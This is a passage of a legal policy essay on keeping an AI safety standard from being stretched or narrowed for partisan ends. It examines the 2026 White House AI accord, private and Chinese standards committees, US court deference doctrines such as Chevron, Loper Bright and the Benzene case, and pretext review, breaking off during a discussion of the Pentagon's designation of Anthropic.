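The United States has so far adopted a much lighter approach than any of these plans. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, each company promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

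The companies agreed to meet regularly to draw up safety standards and best practices as models improve, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the accord at length. No government agency, standards body or outside expert has a role in that process.

The deadlines that followed did not change this. On December 3, the White House announced that the six companies would each hire an external auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31. They also committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31, 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "internal" suggests that each company can set its own minimum, so there could be six different ones. Stan (2026) adds in *White House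 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors can't make up for the missing standard. Their task under the accord is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could therefore honestly approve a weak control that worked as designed. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in strict requirements, complains in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

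The government may still take a larger role. Its AI task force adopted a charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how Washington should handle AI. Two senior officials lead a working group on the accord. But participants at the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Nobody has to obey the accord, so it offers little to a party that wants to expand the meaning of safety. It also doesn't stop anyone from narrowing that meaning. A company under commercial pressure could lower its own minimum without asking anyone, and this wouldn't count as partisan under the definition used here because the motive would be money.

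### Do private standards resist partisanship?

The best argument for private standards is that a new president can't replace the people who write them. CEN and CENELEC need the votes of national bodies from more than 30 countries, whose governments rarely all share the same politics. An international accounting board doesn't change its members after an American election. A party that wanted to read "safety" as "political balance" would have to win over engineers and rival companies in many places, most of whom would have no reason to help.

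American law makes this protection hard to combine with real power. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) that Congress could not let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Private bodies may help make binding rules, but a government agency has to supervise them. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the powers of a private horse racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not overrule its policy choices. Congress gave the commission that power within six weeks. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculates the charges, reasoning that the responsible agency kept the final decision.

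A private standards body that could block an AI model would need such a supervisor too, and after *Slaughter* the president controls nearly every body that could fill that role. The standards body would be insulated from him only as far as its supervisor allowed. A voluntary body would avoid this problem, but it couldn't stop a company from releasing a model. The private verifiers in Transformer's proposal face a similar choice. They would lose their accreditation if they lost their independence, so a party that captured the accreditor could decide which verifiers counted as independent.

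Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Crowell & Moring's *Declaration of No Independence* recounts how the Supreme Court removed one of the board's two layers of protection from dismissal in 2010. In 2025 a House bill would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, a plan that the business scholars Ramanna and Shroff called a strategic blunder. The bill failed, but on January 30, 2026, Trump's SEC chair announced a new set of members. Jacobin's *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026) described them as Trump loyalists and former executives of companies they would oversee. Jacobin is a socialist magazine and hardly a neutral judge of appointments, but the power to make them all at once is not in dispute. The announcement changed who checks whether auditors apply the accounting standards,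 without changing the standards.

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published basic security requirements for generative AI services. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, damaging the country's image and promoting terrorism. Discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights come later in the list.

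The committee turned these risks into ordinary-looking tests. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first group and 20 for most of the others. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, some of them about Chinese politics and history. A full national standard with much the same approach took effect in November 2025.

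An engineer could run these tests without holding any view about socialism. The value came from 2023 regulations, which already required generative AI services to uphold core socialist values, and the committee's job was to make that measurable. TC260 works under the Chinese government, so its example doesn't show how a private committee would respond to similar pressure, but it does refute the idea that technical form keeps politics out. The imagined government in case B, which reads a mass-casualty ban to cover ideological bias, could use the same method. A committee could write 2,000 questions about race and gender, choose a pass mark and call the result a safety test.

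### What a committee filters out and what it passes on

A committee's response to case B would depend on its instructions. If lawmakers asked it for tests of "mass-casualty harm", someone would have to propose a measurement that connects a model's opinions to deaths, and the other members could ask for evidence. The proposal would probably fail for lack of it, as would one for case A, the reading that covers election lies. If lawmakers asked for tests of "ideological bias", the members would not have that objection and would argue about sample sizes instead. NIST was in much the same position in 2025, when the administration told it to remove misinformation and diversity from its risk framework.

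Committees also block some partisan projects by being slow. A new government can't rewrite a standard in its first hundred days, and some projects will be abandoned before the committee votes. But slowness delays responses to real dangers as well as to political fashions. The regulator in case C, who worries about systems that automate AI research, might wait three years for an agreed test while the systems change every few months. Committee members whose employers sell such systems would have good technical reasons to ask for more time, and some may be sincere in giving them.

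A standards committee usually does little to scrutinize the choice of *t*. It takes the figure from the law, or from its members' sense of what is practical, which usually means what their employers already do. The way a floor refers to a standard therefore matters. If an entrenched law requires models to meet a committee's standard "as amended from time to time", the committee can lower the floor by an ordinary vote, even though the legislature needs two-thirds to change it. Fixing one edition in the law prevents this, but the tests will soon be out of date. Drafters could avoid the worst of both problems by writing the harm and the acceptable risk into the floor and leaving only the methods of measurement to the committee.

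## How far courts should defer to an agency's reading of "safe"

If a regulator stops a company from releasing a model, the company will probably sue, and judges will then have to decide how much weight to give the regulator's reading of the safety floor. If they accept any reasonable reading instead of working out the meaning themselves, the regulator is the interpreter in practice. American judges have changed their approach several times since the 1940s, most recently in 2024.

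### Degrees of deference

The weakest form of deference comes from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a dispute about overtime pay for workers at a meatpacking plant who spent nights on call as firefighters. A federal official had published his view of the law, and the Supreme Court held that judges should weigh such a view by its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency over time, and can reject it if they aren't persuaded.

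*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) went much further. The Reagan administration had allowed states to treat all the polluting equipment at a factory as one "stationary source", so an owner could add a polluting machine if they cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists sued, and the Supreme Court told judges to ask first whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If it hadn't, they had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if they would have read the law differently or the agency had changed its position. The justices reasoned that filling a gap in a statute is often a policy choice, and that voters can hold a president, but not a judge, responsible for such choices.

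Forty years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) overruled *Chevron*. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to "decide all relevant questions of law", and the majority concluded that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves. Judges may still consult the agency's view, as in *Skidmore*. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had given judges power over every open question, "no matter how expertise-driven or policy-laden".

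Agencies kept more power than she suggested in her protest. Under the same 1946 law, judges can overturn an agency's policy choices only if they are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and its findings in formal proceedings only if they lack substantial evidence. A judge checks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and explained its decision, but doesn't redo the agency's work.

This kind of review can stop a government from weakening a safety rule. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court rejected the decision two years later because officials hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with part of the ruling, thought a change of government was a perfectly good reason to reconsider the costs and benefits. Under this standard a new administration may change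 policy, but it has to give reasons that fit the evidence.

Congress can also still give an agency discretion over what a word means. The majority in *Loper Bright* cited a law that requires nuclear companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase that Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define. The majority added that words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" can leave an agency flexibility. In such cases judges determine the limits of the agency's discretion and check that it reasoned sensibly within them. Congress doesn't need to use specific wording to delegate in this way, as Sohoni points out in *Chevron's Legacy*, but an ambiguous word alone no longer gives an agency this discretion.

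The three parts of a safety determination therefore get different treatment in federal court:

| Part of the decision | Who mainly decides | What a judge asks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and severity of the harm (*p* and *s*) | The agency | Does the evidence support the finding, and did the agency explain it? |
| Acceptable risk (*t*) | The agency, if Congress delegated the choice | Did the agency stay within its limits and give sensible reasons? |
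| Harms the text covers (*H*) | The judge | What is the best reading of the words? |

Under this division, a regulator applying the imagined ban on "an unreasonable risk of mass-casualty harm" would probably keep some discretion over what counts as "unreasonable", while judges would decide what "mass-casualty harm" means.

Many disputes mix law and fact, and a judge who wants control of the answer can call a mixed question legal. Anuj Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, expects the ruling to change little in practice, partly because such disputes are so common and agencies still know more about the facts. The ruling rests on a federal statute, so it doesn't govern how California's judges treat a state agency's reading of SB 53. California courts already follow an approach much like *Skidmore*.

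### How safe is "safe"? The Benzene case

The leading American ruling on the word "safe" is the Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical, also present in petrol, that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal workplace limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment to reduce the exposure of some 35,000 workers.

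OSHA had strong evidence of harm well above 10 parts per million but very little at or below that level. It relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, OSHA assumed that no exposure was harmless unless someone proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as the industry could manage without ruin. In effect, it set *t* at zero and let feasibility alone determine the limit.

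Five justices voted against the new limit, though they didn't agree on why. Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality (the largest group on the winning side) that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. Before tightening the limit, OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" under the old one.

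Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2% benzene if the chance of death was one in a thousand. The second risk is a million times the first. Stevens ruled out a *t* of zero but left OSHA to decide, in the first instance, where between the two risks the line should fall.

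He also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". This is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the agency only had to show that workers probably faced a significant risk, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, not that any particular worker would probably die. It did not need scientific certainty, and could use cautious assumptions that might overprotect workers, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions.

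OSHA might have met this test using its opponents' evidence. An industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that rate works out to roughly one death per 2,000 workers, much closer to Stevens's one in a thousand than to his one in a billion. But OSHA refused to rely on the calculation and made no finding that a risk of that size was significant.

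Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, called the plurality's treatment of the evidence "extraordinarily arrogant". Congress had told OSHA to act on the best available evidence because it knew the science would often be incomplete. Marshall argued that the plurality's test would make workers bear the uncertainty when nobody could measure a risk. Rehnquist agreed with Stevens only about the result. He thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to choose between workers' lives and employers' money without any real guidance.

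OSHA could still regulate after the decision. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its limits on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, and ruled that the agency didn't have to weigh the costs against the benefits. OSHA also prepared a proper risk assessment for benzene and in 1987 again set the limit at 1 part per million, but workers had waited nine years since the agency first chose that limit.

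For AI, the significant-risk test would stop a regulator from banning a model merely because nobody could prove it harmless. This would help protect against partisan expansion, since nobody can prove that a political opinion will never lead to a death. But Marshall's objection is stronger for AI than it was for benzene. OSHA could count leukaemia cases in rubber factories, whereas an AI regulator has no pandemics caused by language models to count and would have to defend an estimate built from laboratory tests and expert opinion. A government that wanted to do nothing could also use the test as an excuse by saying that it couldn't establish a significant risk.

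### Refusing to stretch a safety power

In the Benzene case, nobody doubted that OSHA could regulate a carcinogen in a factory. Judges have been more skeptical when an agency has used an old safety law to regulate something new.

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco, arguing that nicotine is a drug and cigarettes are devices for delivering it. This argument fit the wording of the FDA's statute fairly well, since the statute covers products intended to affect how the body functions. But in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency 5–4. The majority reasoned that the FDA could never find cigarettes safe and so would have to ban them, but Congress had passed several tobacco laws that assumed they would stay on sale. It also doubted that Congress had meant to delegate a decision of such economic and political importance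 through such cryptic language.

Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the FDA was entitled to change its position when the facts changed, especially since tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. The agency had long denied having authority over tobacco, but it had since obtained better evidence that nicotine was addictive and that the companies knew it. Congress gave the FDA that authority in 2009.

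The COVID-19 pandemic produced two similar disputes. In the first, the CDC halted evictions under a 1944 law that lets the federal government take measures needed to stop diseases from spreading between states, and that lists examples such as fumigation and pest control. The CDC reasoned that evicted tenants would move into crowded homes or shelters and infect others. In August 2021 the Supreme Court blocked the eviction ban 6–3. The majority thought that on the government's reading the CDC could also require free grocery deliveries for the sick. Cases A and B raise the same worry, that a long enough chain of causes connects a safety law to almost anything. Breyer replied for the dissenters that infections were rising steeply and that the public gained nothing from judges second-guessing the CDC.

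Five months later the Supreme Court blocked an OSHA rule that required employees of larger companies to be vaccinated or to wear masks and take weekly tests. The rule rested on the same 1970 law as the benzene limit. It covered 84 million workers, and OSHA had estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The majority held that OSHA may regulate workplace dangers but not a danger that people also face at home, at school and at sports events. The three dissenters answered that workers can't choose whom they share a room with for eight hours. They asked whether an agency with expertise in workplace safety or a court without it should decide how much protection workers need. The same day, though, the Court voted 5–4 to uphold a vaccine requirement for staff at hospitals and care homes that receive federal money, finding that it fitted the government's established power to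 protect patients.

The Supreme Court first named this line of reasoning the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plants and climate change. Under the doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast significance, particularly one it has never used before, needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a broad phrase.

Until 2026 the major questions doctrine had mainly hurt Democratic administrations. That February, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a law allowing him to "regulate" imports in an emergency. The government wanted an exception for emergencies and foreign affairs, but Chief Justice Roberts answered that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine" (quoted in May and Myers, *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*,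 2026). Justice Gorsuch in effect tested the government's reading by swapping the parties. He warned that if the tariffs stood, a future Democratic president could put tariffs on petrol cars to fight climate change (E&E News, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*).

Of the eight justices who heard the vaccine, climate, student-loan and tariff cases, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett voted against the government in all four. The other five voted against the president of one party and for the president of the other. They may have had good legal reasons, because the statutes were very different. But a litigant who could predict most of the votes from the president's party would find it hard to see the doctrine as neutral.

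The future of the major questions doctrine is also uncertain. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's tariff opinion that relied on it, and Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Barrett now regards the doctrine as a form of ordinary interpretation too. According to Lawfare, she doubts that judges may reject the best reading of a statute by demanding extra clarity. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), law professor Ronald Levin expects the doctrine to survive but to matter less than once seemed likely.

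### Does deference make judging less partisan?

If judges' politics affect how they read a safety law, telling them to accept an agency's reasonable reading ought to reduce the effect. *Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?* (Miles and Sunstein 2006) tested whether *Chevron* had done this. It covered 69 Supreme Court decisions from 1989 to 2005 and 253 appeals court decisions from 1990 to 2004. The appeals court decisions all involved the Environmental Protection Agency or the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers. One of its methods counted an agency's decision as liberal if a business challenged it.

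Judges' politics still mattered a great deal. The most conservative justices were 30 percentage points more likely to uphold a conservative agency decision than a liberal one, while the more liberal justices were 27 points more likely to uphold a liberal decision than a conservative one. In the appeals courts, Democratic appointees were about 14 points more likely than Republican appointees to uphold a liberal decision and 19 points less likely to uphold a conservative one. These gaps were larger when all three judges on a panel were appointees of the same party. But judges had applied *Chevron* in all but 26 of the 253 appeals cases, so the study couldn't show how they would have ruled without it.

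*Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (Barnett, Boyd and Walker, 2018) covers every published appeals court decision from 2003 to 2013 that considered *Chevron* or *Skidmore*, a total of 1,613 agency interpretations. The most liberal panels accepted conservative interpretations 51% of the time when they applied *Chevron* and 18% when they didn't. The most conservative panels accepted liberal interpretations 66% of the time when they applied *Chevron* and 18% when they didn't.

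They also measured the gap between liberal and conservative panels. It was 63 points without *Chevron* and 25 with it for liberal interpretations, and 36 points without it and 23 with it for conservative ones. Judges still voted along political lines under *Chevron*, though considerably less than without it. The remaining gaps are not far from those that Miles and Sunstein found, so the two studies are more consistent than their opposite conclusions suggest.

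The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat. Judges chose when to apply *Chevron*, and a panel that already meant to uphold an agency could cite it as the reason. Panels were also more likely to find a statute clear, and so avoid deferring, when they disliked the agency's reading. Still, a fall from 63 points to 25 is large, and the study warned in 2018 that ending *Chevron* could give partisanship a bigger role.

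Nobody has properly tested that warning since *Loper Bright*. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), written for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours regulation, examined 91 rulings from the first fourteen months after the decision. Agencies won 57% of them. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) had found that agencies won 71% of cases between 2003 and 2013, and more when judges applied *Chevron*. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that favours less regulation, welcomed the drop as the ruling's intended effect. A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* thought win rates had stayed "pretty consistent". All these comparisons are imperfect, because people bring different lawsuits when the rules change.

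Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which judges decided that Congress had given the agency discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which they thought the statute was unambiguous. Agencies won 8 of the 15 cases in which judges used any part of *Skidmore*, about the same rate as in similar cases where judges didn't use it. The numbers are small, but they suggest to anyone drafting a safety floor that an agency gains far more from an express grant of discretion than from a reputation for expertise.

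Goodwin and Holm didn't record which president had appointed the judges. The closest evidence comes from Bloomberg Government's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB’s Court Tests*. The labour board generally did worse in circuits where Republican presidents had appointed most of the active judges, and better in some of those with a majority of Democratic appointees. The appeals court in Washington, DC, was an exception. Democratic appointees hold seven of its eleven active seats, but it sided with the board in 76% of its decisions, in line with the board's win rate across all circuits. The analysis compares courts, not the years before and after *Loper Bright*, so it doesn't show whether the appointing president's party matters more than it used to.

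Deference can also weaken a safety law, because the agency may be partisan. Under *Chevron*, judges had to accept the reading of whichever administration was in office, as long as it was permissible, and the original case upheld a looser reading of a pollution law. Agencies used this freedom to change their readings less than critics feared. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, followed two decades of regulations that one appeals court had upheld under *Chevron* and found that agencies rarely reversed their readings. But a president who can fire an agency's leaders can demand a reversal more easily than before. Independent judges can then stop the agency from narrowing a safety law. ASAE's *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities and Risks* (2026) describes a federal court in Maryland that relied on *Loper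 Bright* to rule against a Trump administration health insurance regulation, because the statute probably required more protection than the government was offering.

### Canada and the European Union

Canadian judges defer to agencies on most questions of law as well as fact, but they demand good reasons. In *Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto whose parents were undercover Russian spies. Canada doesn't give citizenship at birth to the children of foreign diplomats and certain other employees of foreign governments, and the official read this exception to include the children of spies. The Supreme Court of Canada held that judges should normally ask whether a decision is reasonable, not whether they would have made it. It found the cancellation unreasonable because the official had ignored strong signs that the exception covered only the children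 of people with diplomatic privileges.

Canadian judges still decide for themselves on constitutional questions and on legal questions of central importance to the whole legal system. An agency that departs from its usual practice also has to explain why. That requirement would help stop a new government from quietly changing what "unsafe" means, though a clever official can write good reasons for a partisan decision.

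In the EU, judges interpret legislation themselves but overturn complex scientific assessments only for a "manifest error", a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. They also check whether the evidence is accurate, complete and capable of supporting the conclusion. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might make human infections harder to treat, although its own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban. It accepted that politicians may depart from expert advice as a precaution, but they must give reasons of a scientific standard comparable to that of the advice and can't act on a purely hypothetical risk. A European government that wanted to treat election lies as a mass-casualty danger would need evidence that the risk was more than hypothetical.

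### The doctrines applied to cases A, B and C

In case A, a government reads the ban on mass-casualty risks to cover election misinformation. An American judge following *Loper Bright* would quickly conclude that a false claim about vote counts is not itself a mass-casualty harm. The government would reply that it has made a factual finding that such claims can get people killed, not added a harm to the list, and judges are supposed to respect an agency's findings. The government in case B could say the same about biased models. This argument would let both governments avoid the strictest form of review, but they would still need evidence for each step, and so far they have offered almost none. A careful judge would reject both readings as arbitrary. The main risk is that a judge who shares the government's politics won't look closely.

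In Case C, the regulator wants to cover systems that automate AI research. Its reading should hold up better under the same review if it has good test results. The regulator would need to show that the tests supported its estimate of the risk and that it had explained why a risk of that size was unreasonable. It would not need to show that a catastrophe was likely.

The major questions doctrine could block all three. Policing what the country's most popular chatbots may say about politics is obviously a major question, which rules out A and B. C is vulnerable too, because stopping AI companies from automating their research would affect a large part of the economy, no agency has ever done it, and the imagined ban doesn't mention it. A judge could therefore reject C without looking at the evidence that separates it from A and B. Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and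 AI regulation* calls the doctrine a "shark" waiting to obstruct federal AI rules. The doctrine particularly threatens rules about new dangers, since agencies have no long history of regulating them.

The major questions doctrine also misses some partisan readings, because a government's decision to block one unfriendly company's model may be too small to count as a major question. The doctrine does little to prevent contraction and can even support it. According to ASAE, the Trump administration cites the doctrine as a reason to repeal earlier rules.

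Its defenders would say that judges are only sending the question back to elected legislators, who can answer it clearly. That reply is weaker for an entrenched floor. Congress took nine years to give the FDA authority over tobacco, even though it needed only an ordinary majority in the House and enough votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Extending an entrenched floor could take a two-thirds vote. In the meantime, the legislature could pass an ordinary law against automated AI research, but the next majority could repeal it, so the law would protect less securely against this new danger than the floor does against older ones.

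Judges should focus more on the quality of the evidence than on the size of the policy. They should interpret the list of harms themselves, since letting each administration redefine it would defeat the purpose of entrenchment. They should accept an agency's well-supported findings on *p* and *s* even if they would have weighed the tests differently. They should let an agency set *t* only where the legislature has clearly asked it to.

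Drafters can make that easier. When the Supreme Court heard arguments about *Chevron* in January 2024, Kagan asked the lawyers to imagine Congress had passed an AI law with "all kinds of delegations", according to WatersTechnology's *Chevron's absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*. A safety floor could contain one narrow delegation, modelled on the nuclear law, that lets the regulator add new ways a model could cause mass deaths but not new kinds of harm. That would give case C the clear authorization it lacks. The governments in cases A and B could try to use the same power, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could dismiss a regulator who refused to help them. But those governments would have to publish findings that connect a model's words to mass deaths and defend them in court.

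## Courts testing whether a safety measure is really about safety

A government can act within its legal powers, produce some evidence and still use safety as a cover for another aim. Judges check for this in two main ways. In pretext review, they ask whether the official reason is the real one. In a proportionality test, which is standard in Canada and most of Europe, they ask whether the stated aim justifies the measure, whatever officials privately wanted. Where judges can strike down statutes, they can also apply proportionality to safety laws passed by the legislature.

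### How the tests work

The leading American pretext case is about the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross planned to add a citizenship question and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question soon after taking office, and that his staff had then looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that Ross had the power to ask the question and reasonable grounds for doing so, but ruled against him 5–4 because the reason he had given was contrived.

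Officials rarely admit to a pretext, so judges look for indirect signs. Officials may have made the decision before they had evidence for it, changed their reasons during the lawsuit, skipped their usual procedure, or acted elsewhere as if the danger didn't exist. A government that loses can usually try again with an honest reason, though Ross ran out of time because the census forms had to be printed.

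Proportionality has four steps. Suppose the government in case B, which reads a ban on mass-casualty risks to cover ideological bias, blocks a model. A judge would ask:

1. What is the stated aim, and is it legitimate? Preventing mass deaths clearly is.
2. Is there evidence that the measure serves the aim? The government has almost none.
3. Would a less restrictive measure work about as well? Testing the model on emergencies might.
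4. Is the burden on the company and its users out of proportion to the benefit?

Almost any government can pass the first step, since it only has to name a respectable aim. Case B would probably fail the second step. At the fourth step, a judge has to decide how much loss a given amount of safety justifies, which comes close to choosing *t*, the acceptable level of risk.

### Clinic rules in Texas

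In 2013 Texas passed two safety rules for abortion clinics. One required their doctors to have admitting privileges (permission to admit and treat patients) at a hospital within 30 miles, and the other required their buildings to meet the standards for surgical centres. As the first rule took effect, the number of clinics fell from about 40 to about 20. The trial judge found that the second would leave only seven or eight.

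Clinics and doctors sued, and Texas lost 5–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016). Justice Breyer's majority weighed each rule's medical benefit against its burden on women's constitutional right to an abortion, and found "few, if any, health benefits". When the justices asked Texas's lawyer for one woman whom the admitting-privileges rule would have helped, he couldn't point to any in the evidence. The rule was also hard for even skilled doctors to satisfy, because hospitals often give privileges only to doctors who admit a certain number of patients a year, and abortion patients rarely need a hospital.

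Breyer also compared abortion with other procedures. Childbirth was about 14 times as likely as abortion to kill the patient, yet Texas let midwives deliver babies at home. Colonoscopies also had a higher death rate, but the state didn't require them to be done in surgical centres. A government that regulates one small risk strictly and ignores larger, related ones may have an aim other than safety. The majority never accused Texas legislators of lying, and by weighing the evidence it could reject a weak safety claim without deciding what they had wanted.

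Justice Clarence Thomas objected that this was much stricter than the test in the Court's earlier abortion cases. Justice Samuel Alito doubted the clinic figures because some clinics might have closed for other reasons. The case mattered well beyond Texas because at least 25 states were thought to have one or both kinds of rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Abortion and Whole Woman’s Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016).

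FindLaw describes Louisiana's admitting-privileges law as almost word-for-word identical to Texas's. When the Supreme Court heard a challenge to it, Brett Kavanaugh had replaced Anthony Kennedy, who had voted to strike down the Texas law. In *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), the Court struck down Louisiana's law 5–4, but only because Chief Justice Roberts felt bound by the 2016 Texas decision, from which he had dissented. He refused to weigh the law's benefits against its burdens and asked mainly whether it put a substantial obstacle in women's way. Under that approach, a rule that barely helps patients can survive if its burden is small enough.

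Amy Coney Barrett then replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and in *Dobbs* (2022) the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Judges now uphold an abortion law if legislators could rationally have thought it would serve a legitimate interest, such as patient safety, so Texas's clinic rules would easily pass. The medical evidence about admitting privileges had hardly changed since 2016, but three of the five justices in that year's majority had left or were about to leave.

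A defender of *Dobbs* would say that the weighing had to end because the right it protected was never in the Constitution. That position is legally coherent, so the episode doesn't discredit evidence-based review in general, though it does show that such review can depend on a few judicial appointments.

### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Community banned growth hormones in cattle, and from 1989 it also kept out beef from treated animals. American farmers used the hormones widely. The United States and Canada suspected that Europe was protecting its own farmers and took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

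WTO rules let a government choose its own level of protection, even zero risk, but a food-safety measure must rest on a risk assessment. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body read this requirement fairly generously. A government didn't have to quantify the risk and could rely on a respected minority of scientists, but the science had to reasonably support the particular measure. Most of Europe's studies examined the cancer risk from hormones in general, not from residues in beef. One scientist had estimated that treated beef might give cancer to about one woman in a million, but he hadn't studied the residues himself, and the Appellate Body found his opinion insufficient.

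Europe lost because it had not based its ban on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body overturned an earlier finding of disguised protectionism, partly because European consumers had been genuinely anxious about hormones. Requiring a risk assessment catches measures driven by sincere fear as well as those that hide favouritism. This would suit a safety floor, since an honest official can also expand it without evidence. The requirement also lets the government choose *t* while checking its claim about *p*, the probability of harm.

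The ruling didn't end the ban. In 1999 the United States put tariffs on about $117 million a year of European goods. Europe commissioned more studies and passed a revised ban in 2003. The two sides settled in 2009, when Europe agreed to import more hormone-free beef.

### An Australian removal notice

Under the Online Safety Act, Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order a social media company to remove abuse of an adult only if the post meets two conditions. An ordinary reasonable person would have to conclude that the author probably intended to cause serious harm to a particular Australian, and that someone in the target's position would find the post menacing, harassing or offensive. Serious harm can be psychological, but ordinary distress or anger doesn't count.

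In early 2024 Chris Elston, a Canadian campaigner against medical transition for minors, posted on X about Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man chosen for a World Health Organization expert panel. Elston called Cook a woman and suggested that transgender people belonged in psychiatric wards. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove the post. X blocked it in Australia, and both X and Elston asked for a review. On July 1, 2025, the Administrative Review Tribunal cancelled the order. It agreed that the post was offensive but wasn't satisfied that an ordinary reader would conclude Elston had intended serious harm. The tribunal noted that he had expressed similar views elsewhere without malice.

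Australian law let the tribunal re-examine the facts and decide for itself, so it didn't have to find a pretext or defer to the commissioner. It never suggested that she was acting for a party. The outcome depended on Parliament's requirement of intended serious harm, which kept a dispute about gender identity from becoming one about whether offensive opinions are unsafe. But a tribunal can judge the tone of a post more easily than a virology test, so a similar review of an AI model would need members with technical training.

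### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American judges tested a security claim about an AI company in 2026. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon on terms that forbade its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, and on February 26 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He formally designated the company on March 3 under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

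In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is close to a checklist of the signs of pretext:

- Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday. The four-page memo that contained the government's whole rationale was dated the following Monday.
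- The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during military operations. Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government didn't dispute this.
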